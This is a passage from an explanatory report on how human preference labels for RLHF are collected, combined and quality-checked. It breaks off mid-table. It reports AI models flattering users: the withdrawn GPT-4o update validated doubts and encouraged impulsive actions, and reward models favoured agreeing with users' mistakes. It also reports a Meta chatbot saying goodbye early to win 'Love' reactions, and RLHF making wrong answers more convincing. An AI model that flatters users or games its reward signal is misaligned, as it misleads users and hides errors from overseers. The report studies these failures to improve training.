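| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement with one another or with the developer | Keep the share who gave each label |
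| Holding authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement with one another or with the developer | Use a fair rule, with majority voting as a starting point |

InstructGPT is an example of the first role, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early assistant is closer to the second, because its developers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

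Authority is the least familiar role. When an annotator has authority, their label matters because of whom they represent, rather than because it is likely to be correct, as an expert's is. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has such authority. A representative group might have it if the developer had agreed to be bound by the group's decisions, much as a government can create an independent body and then accept its rulings.

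Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. A developer who recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff no longer has a cross-section. If the developer still advertises the result as the public's choice, it also shifts responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who had little control over it. Unclear roles may also cause some of the disagreement that developers measure. InstructGPT's annotators judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne notes that they could reasonably have wondered whose idea of "harmless" to apply.

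### Ways to preserve disagreement

A developer can train a reward model to predict the range of scores people would give an answer, instead of a single score. *Diverging Preferences* tested models that predict an average and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, these models chose the preferred answer about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%) and were better at identifying pairs of answers that people disagreed about. They scored 0.615 on a measure of this ability where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, while the ordinary model scored 0.458. They are still too unreliable to decide automatically which questions are contested.

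Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar method to make reward models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. When tested on jailbreaks, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The rate was 13% for a model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of it. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method works here because a helpful but dangerous answer scores high on one criterion and low on the other.

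This approach needs several labels for at least some of the data, and it leaves open how the language model should answer. One option is for the model to give each answer in the same proportion as the population does. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues this aim with data on human values, and notes that few researchers have tried to train models for it. Matching makes sense if the model is supposed to simulate public opinion, but it is a poor way to choose the length of an answer. If 60% of users like short answers, and the model gives short answers to a random 60% of users and long answers to the rest, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% get the length they want. Giving everyone a short answer would satisfy 60%. On the eviction question, a model can do better than matching by explaining the main views in one answer.

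**Modelling groups or individuals.** If a model can predict who prefers what, it could in principle satisfy everyone. Coyne describes jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts how each annotator would label an item and lets the developer decide who sits on the jury. The lawyers chose a full explanation 80% of the time and the tenants 30%, so a jury with equal numbers of each would choose it 55% of the time, whatever the mix in the original data. This makes the weighting visible and easy to change, but someone still has to choose it.

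Personal models need a lot of data about each person. HelpSteer3's annotators supplied an average of only 20 to 30 labels each, spread over many subjects, which is very little for learning someone's tastes. The developer also has to store information about users and work out which preferences apply to each new user. Using demographic groups requires less data, but the low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests that predictions based on them would often be wrong for individuals. For a preference as simple as length, letting users say what they want is easier.

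A max-min objective protects the worst-off group by choosing the answer whose lowest group rating is highest.

| Answer | The 60% who like brevity | The 40% who like detail | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Long | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 4 |

Maximising the average selects the short answer, while the max-min rule selects the medium one. Under the max-min rule, the second group gains two points and the larger first group loses three. This trade-off may be reasonable when the stakes are high for a minority, as with the Pell Grant. But the result depends on how the developer defines the groups, and a small group with extreme views could determine the answer for everyone. The rule also requires comparing one group's scores with another's, which is difficult if the groups use the scale differently.

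A senior annotator can adjudicate each disagreement, or the annotators can discuss it. If 39% of the 1,000 lease comparisons were split and an adjudicator at $50 an hour spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 65 hours and cost $3,250, compared with $25,000 for the original labels. Adjudication is the right approach when someone has made an error, such as miscounting the days. When annotators differ only in taste, it just replaces their preferences with the adjudicator's.

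### The case for a single standard

A model that follows one standard is easier to test, and users can learn what to expect from it. Coyne argues that developers who follow their own judgement remain fully accountable for the results, whereas deferring to annotators spreads the responsibility. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their products respond to customers. A single standard can still accommodate different users, for example by having the model answer briefly unless the user asks for more, or ask what an ambiguous prompt means.

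The objection is that a few people at a company would then decide how a model treats questions that divide the public. This objection is weak for questions of tone but considerably stronger for political ones. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate data for each kind of question: the developer's judgement for style, people with relevant knowledge for facts, community views for offensiveness, and a representative group with real authority for political controversies. Running several processes costs more than running one, but it avoids using a single label for four different questions.

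It leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict, for example when many people find the most accurate answer offensive. Coyne replies that developers can ask the same question about the weights, namely whether to set them by their own judgement, by evidence or by public authority. That is consistent, but someone must still decide which of these to use. So far developers have mostly made that decision themselves, as OpenAI did when it set the order of priorities for InstructGPT's annotators.

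## Whether labels record stable and sound judgements

Every method of combining labels assumes that a label records something the annotator thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this assumption first. The simplest check is to show an annotator the same item twice. If an annotator prefers the shorter of two answers about a lease on Monday and the longer one on Thursday, a developer who asked only on Monday would record a clear preference for brevity and miss the inconsistency.

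### Answers without opinions behind them

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Similarly, an annotator who has to rate a routine reply to "Hello" may have no opinion about it.

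A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate. Constructed preferences still contain some information. If an annotator would choose the short answer in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on that weak preference. But a model may also learn from features that shouldn't matter, such as which answer came first.

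Showing annotators the same item twice won't reveal whether they interpret a criterion such as "helpful" differently from one another, because each may apply the same interpretation both times. To find out, a developer has to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, whose participants rated models' answers to their own prompts, and in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you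 today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Both percentages probably overstate how often people changed their minds, since it's reasonable to give different answers different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. An appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. This larger pool probably includes many cases where several models answered the same prompt.

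The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results differed in the direction they considered correct. The other three pairs are a better test because each contains two versions of what the researchers judged to be the same request.

| Request, worded in two ways | Average harm scores | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
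|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, individual annotators often gave very different scores, but the differences cancelled out in the average. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and one annotator's score fell from 100 to 0. Pooling scores would not remove a shift like this. However, annotators may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

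To explain the contradictions in PRISM, the researchers examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model all matched. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The other four looked like mistakes, such as giving a reply that only repeated the prompt a score of 47 one time and 1 the other.

All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk went into the non-attitude group. This is weak evidence for the classification, because the coding rules treated small talk as something nobody could plausibly have a preference about. A greeting can also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation. "How can I help you today?" is a good opening but an odd reply halfway through. The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels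 in general.

### Whether inconsistency changes the result

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether less consistent annotators affect majority verdicts about harm. For each PluriHarms annotator, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected among random prompts the same person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They also repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

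This measure of inconsistency has a serious weakness, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator scores four self-harm prompts 100 each, while another scores them 40, 60, 80 and 100 because some are much worse than others. The second annotator looks less consistent but may be more discerning. Someone who gives every prompt in a theme the maximum score will look both strict and consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores. The 18.6% figure also lacks a comparison with random halves of the annotators, which would disagree about some borderline prompts too.

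The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. The study therefore shows that the choice of annotators can change a verdict, but it does not show that the more consistent annotators were right.

### Objections to the study

The simplest alternative explanation for the contradictions is that annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and content of the prompt. This is only partly convincing, because passing a check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment, and giving a greeting three very different scores looks a lot like carelessness. Their stronger evidence is that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency,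 so a developer could not fix the problem by screening out one type of person.

Another objection is that better statistical models could handle the noise, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a missing opinion and an opinion that depends on wording need different treatment, and they are right that one label per item can't distinguish the two. But a statistical model could use repeated items once a developer has them, so the objection is about which data to collect.

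The researchers argue that some errors are systematic, in response to the possible objection that errors must mostly average out because post-training works well in practice. They concede that nobody knows how common systematic errors are in the data developers use or how much they affect finished models. They answer the complaint that repeat tests cost too much by saying that repeating a small share of items would be enough, which seems right. They also argue that people's judgements will remain important in safety training and evaluation even if models supply more of the labels.

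Smaller studies suggest that stability depends on the question. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026) had one annotator in Italian and one in German judge video descriptions for blind viewers. When the annotators repeated their overall quality ratings, kappa was 0.72 and 0.80. Kappa was between 0.56 and 0.72 for spotting ungrammatical text but only 0.04 for deciding whether a description lacked context.

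In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people who rated the similarity of two texts a second time, in reverse order, never changed their ratings by more than one point on a five-point scale. However, a one-point change is a quarter of that scale and would have counted as inconsistent in PRISM.

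### Errors that annotators share

The harm from non-attitudes depends on how people choose when they have no opinion. Suppose 70% of annotators have a view and pick the better answer 80% of the time, while the other 30% have no view and choose at random. The better answer then wins 71% of comparisons instead of 80%, so it still comes out ahead, as it does with other random errors.

Now suppose the 30% always choose the longer answer. The better answer then wins 86% of the time when it is longer and 56% when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the labels are still 71% accurate, but agreement between two annotators rises from 59% to 63%. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the data had improved, although the reward model would now learn to favour length.

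Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress might start to reward different answers, and that colleagues with the same workload might shift in the same direction. Averaging their labels would not remove a shared shift. The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements, and public datasets rarely record how long annotators had been working or what they had just read.

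Earlier work, including by Singhal and colleagues, linked annotators' preferences to the length of answers, and more recent data show the same pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from a public site where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and choose one. They added answer length to a Bradley–Terry model and found a coefficient of 0.334, so a one-unit advantage in length on their normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. The effect was smaller for simple factual questions, with a coefficient of 0.156.

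*SciArena* (2025) found a coefficient of 0.141 on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimated that differences in length were still associated with a 21.4% difference in win rate when people judged research answers.

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these correlations don't show that people like padding. To separate padding from useful information, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated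 positively with it (0.36).

Part of the bias therefore arises when a reward model learns from labels. If good answers in the training data tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, even though annotators would reject a padded answer. The researchers reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. Across the five features, the average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

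People tended to like lists. In the data used to train the reward models, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, although this collection combines several datasets and people may not have labelled all of it. An answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, only slightly more than chance.

A confident tone can also hide mistakes. Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertively worded answers. Newer research has focused more on length, format and citations, so it's hard to say how strong this effect is with current models.

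Annotators can reward answers that only look right. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time, without making the model better at the task. In a more recent study, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether cited web pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same association with voters' preferences, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. Most voters apparently didn't open the links, much like the crowd workers who rewarded broken links in Anthropic's early data.

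The analysis is only correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may be better in other ways. Voters also seem to be more careful in some settings. *SciArena* found that voters clearly preferred citations that supported the text, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that people penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked for the same preference in reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Public reward models gave the agreeing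 replies a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts.

They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, and choosing from more replies made the result more accurate. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement.

Annotators might reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, though they have not tested this. The conjecture would apply to Llama 2's annotators, who wrote their own prompts, and to ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up.

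### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Readers can use the company's explanation to trace a probable error in labels through to the model's behaviour.

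The labels were users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click records whether a user liked an answer at the time, which may be before they find out whether it was right. A tenant who hopes to leave on 9 May might give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly confirms that date, and discover the mistake only when the landlord objects.

OpenAI turned these clicks into an additional reward signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an answer that agrees with the tenant, while the click signal scores the agreeing answer 1 point above the correction.

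Changing only the weights on the two signals reverses which response leads. With weights of 90% and 10%, correction leads by 0.35. With weights of 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.1. If the model initially agrees with the tenant 10% of the time and the drift penalty β is 0.1, full optimisation reduces agreement to about 0.3% with the first weights and raises it to 23% with the second.

The update then passed OpenAI's main checks. It did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. This was weak reassurance, because such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so a bias in those clicks could also raise the trial score. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

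OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The case is good evidence that a biased reward can get past a large developer's tests and reach the public. It can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and has not published the ratings, the weights or a comparison with a version trained without the new signal. Its two accounts leave some doubt about how new the signal was, since the shorter one describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training. The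 case also doesn't show that paid annotators working from guidelines would have made the same error.

### A controlled test at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on user reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a message a "Love" reaction, a heart that users give to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward received, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

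| Weight on "Love" reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Models trained with these labels said goodbye more often, ended conversations early, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their replies became more cheerful but not longer. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting and that the user should have a wonderful day.

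Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users. A more accurate reward model would therefore not have solved the problem, because a Love reaction was a poor measure of whether a reply had helped.

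## How annotation quality is controlled

Most quality checks compare a label with something else, such as a known answer, another annotator's label, an expert's opinion or the same annotator's earlier choice. These checks catch careless mistakes because those labels often don't match, but they miss errors common to both sides, such as a preference for long answers that annotators and experts share.

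The earlier order for 1,000 lease comparisons, with three judgements on each, cost $25,000 at $50 an hour, or about $8.33 a judgement. If 15 annotators shared the work equally, each would make 200 judgements.

### Screening and training

In a screening test, candidates label a few comparisons before they join a project. The test catches people who lack a necessary skill, such as calculating a notice period, or who have misread the guidelines. It can't catch people who pass but later rush, get tired or hand the work to a chatbot. If 60 candidates are each paid $50 for an hour-long test to fill 15 places, screening costs $3,000.

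Training is cheaper, at $750 for a one-hour session with all 15 annotators, and it can correct a misunderstanding they all share. Some projects rush it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of work at Mercor, describes Katya, the former journalist, joining a project to grade real chatbot conversations. On a Sunday evening, she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and an introductory video call, and then worked until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes complaints about unpaid and inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

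Instructions and tools can make a large difference to annotation quality even when the annotators stay the same. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and used the results to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt required. It rose to 74.2 under the full protocol, which made them look up facts in a search engine and have a language model run any code. The 0.4-point gain may be noise, because the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, but the 3.2-point gain is much less likely to be.

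### Gold items

A gold item is one whose correct label the developer already knows. Developers hide gold items among ordinary work to test annotators. Suppose each annotator gets 20 gold items and must label 14 correctly to pass. Someone who guesses has a 6% chance of passing, and someone who is right 84% of the time has a 3% chance of failing. Testing 15 annotators this way takes 300 judgements and costs $2,500. For lawyers at the $400 an hour that PYMNTS found in recruiters' advertisements, 20 gold items would cost about $1,300 per person.

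Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good gold items have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. If the answer is uncertain, a careful annotator may fail the check. If the item looks different, a careless annotator can spot it and concentrate just long enough to pass. Surveys often include a question that tells people to choose a particular option, but such questions are easy to spot. In experiments on the crowd-work site Prolific, gold items revealed more about how annotators behaved than these questions did.

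Gold items have near-certain answers, so they are usually easy. They catch guessing better than they catch poor judgement on close calls, and an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers will probably pass.

Gold items can damage the data when no single answer is right. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the developer marks the short answer as correct on every gold item. Annotators who report that they prefer the long answer fail and are removed. Agreement between two annotators then rises from 52% to 100%, and the developer may conclude that quality has improved. Annotators who want to keep their jobs also learn to report what they think the developer prefers, so even the remaining labels may not reflect their own opinions.

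Choosing gold items automatically can also penalise good annotators. Liu, Cai and their co-authors used a reward model to find preference items with near-certain answers. If that model scores long answers too highly, an annotator who marks down padding could fail the test.

### Repeated labels and voting

Developers can also buy several labels for each item and use the majority label. If three annotators are each right 84% of the time and make errors independently, all three are right on 59% of items (0.84³) and exactly two are right on another 34% (3 × 0.84² × 0.16). The majority is therefore right 93% of the time.

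| Labels per comparison | Majority correct if errors are independent | Majority correct if everyone errs on the same 10% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84% | 84% | $8,300 |
| Three | 93% | 89% | $25,000 |
| Five | 97% | 90% | $41,700 |

If 10% of comparisons mislead every annotator, for example because the wrong answer is longer, extra labels cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Voting also becomes less efficient as labels are added. If errors are independent, going from one label to three removes about 91 errors per thousand comparisons, at roughly $180 per error removed. Going from three to five removes another 37, at about $450 each.

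A developer can save money by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. Two annotators who are each right 84% of the time agree on 73% of comparisons. At that rate, the job needs about 2,270 judgements instead of 3,000 and costs $18,900, with the same majority labels.

If the labels are only for training a reward model, buying one label each for three times as many comparisons may be better still. Training averages out scattered errors, and the extra prompts cover more situations.

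### Weighting annotators

A simple vote counts a careful lawyer and a hurried novice equally. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how accurate each annotator is and weights their labels accordingly, without needing any known answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe a version that works roughly like this:

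1. Make a first guess at the correct label for every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses, and record how often the annotator gives each label when each answer is correct.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each possible label is correct for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Tracking a separate error rate for each true label helps when an annotator makes one kind of mistake but not the other. If an annotator marks many safe answers as unsafe but never misses an unsafe one, their "safe" labels deserve more trust than their "unsafe" labels.

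Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the method first compares them with the majority vote, they appear to be right 82%, 76% and 76% of the time. This overstates the accuracy of the two weak annotators, because they can outvote the strong one. As the steps are repeated, the estimates gradually separate and, with enough items, approach the true figures.

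If an annotator is equally accurate on both labels, their weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The strong annotator's weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20, and each weak annotator's is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If both weak annotators choose A and the strong one chooses B, B wins by 2.20 to 0.81 and has an 80% probability of being correct. A majority vote among these three would be right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong annotator alone.

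The calculation takes almost no compute, but it needs enough labels from each person to estimate their accuracy. HelpSteer3's annotators averaged 20 to 30 labels each, which would give only a rough estimate. The method also relies on annotators making errors independently. If 12 of the 15 annotators forget the month-end rule, it will rate the three who apply the rule as inaccurate and give their labels less weight. A few gold items that test the rule would reveal the mistake.

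### Expert review and adjudication

An adjudicator settles comparisons that annotators disagree on. With three annotators who are each right 84% of the time, about 40% of comparisons are split. If the adjudicator works as fast as the annotators and is right 95% of the time, the final labels are about 98% correct and the job costs $28,400. That is more accurate than a majority vote of five annotators and about $13,000 cheaper. Adjudication would still be slightly cheaper if the adjudicator earned $200 an hour.

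This calculation again assumes independent errors, which would make all three annotators wrong on only 4 comparisons in 1,000. But if all three forget the month-end rule, they will agree on the wrong date and the adjudicator will never see the item. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous labels, which would cost about $420 for 50 labels. Ideally, they choose their own label before seeing the existing one, so that it doesn't influence them.

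Expert review can fail too. Software developers checked the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set used to test models. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, reports that OpenAI stopped using the set and that a spot check of 138 tasks found substantial problems in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole set would be lower if those 138 were chosen because they looked suspicious, but 82 faulty tasks had still passed the developers' review.

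### Drift checks

Annotators' standards can change during a project because they tire, get used to a model's style or hear about an unwritten rule from a colleague. The simplest check is to repeat some early items later. Ten repeats per annotator would add 150 judgements and cost $1,250.

Ten repeats are too few to judge one person, because someone who normally repeats 82% of their choices would match seven or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time by chance. Across all 150 repeats, though, a fall from 82% to 70% would be hard to explain by chance. If most of the changed choices are switches to the longer answer, the group's standard has probably shifted.

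Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items with different wording and a different order of answers, since either can affect an annotator's choice. None of these checks catches mistakes that annotators make consistently throughout the project.

### Pay and incentives

Annotators who are paid a fixed price per judgement can earn more per hour by working carelessly. A careful annotator needs 33 hours for 200 comparisons, while one who guesses might need three and earns the same. Hourly pay removes that incentive but rewards slow work, which is one reason vendors monitor annotators' screens.

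*Golden Questions* and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) both treat the problem as one of contract design, in which a company can't observe effort and has to base pay on an imperfect measure of it. The company can offer a bonus for passing a test, or it can raise pay steadily with the score. Suppose the careless annotator values the 30 hours saved at $20 an hour, or $600 in all. Under the gold-item test with a pass mark of 14, careful work raises the chance of a bonus from 6% to 97%, so the bonus must be at least $660 to make care worthwhile.

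The developer could add that sum to each annotator's pay or make part of the existing $1,667 depend on passing. The second option still raises costs, because 3% of honest annotators lose $660 through bad luck, and people who dislike that risk will want higher pay to accept it. Adding gold items reduces the risk only slowly. Liu and colleagues calculate that the loss from not being able to observe effort is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of gold items, so halving it takes about four times as many. Bonuses also give annotators a stronger incentive to do whatever the test rewards, including conforming if the answers are matters of taste.

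### Covert use of chatbots

Annotators can save time by using chatbots to write their responses. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowd workers used a language model to produce text. In a later study, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. Both figures are too old and task-specific to indicate current rates.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a chatbot. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. The survey doesn't show how many annotators use chatbots, since one suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to report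 the problem. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in the survey. Researchers worried about chatbot use may also have been more likely to respond.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected chatbot use and 31 had taken precautions, mostly by warning workers or adding attention checks. Ten had disabled copying and pasting. The researchers usually recognised chatbot text by its style or by how quickly it arrived, although a person in a hurry can also answer quickly without a chatbot. Most excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment.

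Only five used automatic detectors, which become much less reliable when someone rewords the text. Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many people's work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers come from chatbots, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human answers. It will flag 90 chatbot answers and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged answers will be human.

Instructions for people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects forbid detectors for the same reason. The document, as quoted by Cox, tells reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to explain their suspicions, in case annotators learn to hide their AI use better. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly. Vendors dismiss people for using AI. One contractor who admitted using it showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter,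 which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor's spokesperson said the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Whether chatbot help is harmful depends on the purpose of the data. Skywork's annotators could consult language models as long as they made the final judgement themselves, and many of the surveyed researchers would accept help with grammar. It is harmful when a developer pays for people's preferences and unknowingly gets a model's. Since annotators who copy the same chatbot agree with one another, copying can make the data look better on ordinary agreement statistics.

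### Scoring annotators without known answers

Comparison labels have no writing style to inspect, but peer prediction offers another way to find annotators who aren't really doing the work. It scores annotators on how well their labels predict their colleagues' labels. Zhang, Pang and their co-authors adapted it to account for annotators' use of chatbots. They have a chatbot label the same items, then group the items by its answer. Within each group, an annotator gains a point when their label matches a colleague's on the same item, and loses a point when it matches that colleague's label on a different item. The final score is the average over many such pairs.

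Suppose that, among comparisons for which the chatbot chose A, careful annotators choose A 70% of the time and agree with one another 80% of the time. Their answers to two different comparisons would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so each annotator scores an average of 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. An annotator who copies the chatbot always chooses A here, and so matches a careful annotator 70% of the time whether or not they are judging the same comparison. The copier's average score is therefore zero, as is that of someone who guesses at random.

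The researchers tested this by replacing some annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On a set of preference comparisons, the new method scored a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time. Dawid–Skene did so 68% of the time, and only 41% in the worst tenth of trials, which is worse than chance. Dawid–Skene treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it gives annotators high scores when many of them copy a chatbot. It often did better than the new method when all the cheaters were careless annotators rather than chatbot users.

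An 85% success rate is high enough to help decide whose work to review, but too low to justify dismissing anyone. Some original annotators scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder items or had themselves cheated. The method is weaker against people who form their own opinion and then blend it with a chatbot's, or who use a chatbot very different from the developer's. It can also penalise an honest annotator with unusual tastes, because it rewards only opinions that colleagues partly share.

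### How much wrong labels hurt

If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, a reward model learns a reward gap of about two between them. Reversing 20% of the labels at random would reduce A's share to 73% and halve the gap.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing up to 30% of the labels. They compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two models' answers were equally good.

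| Training method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
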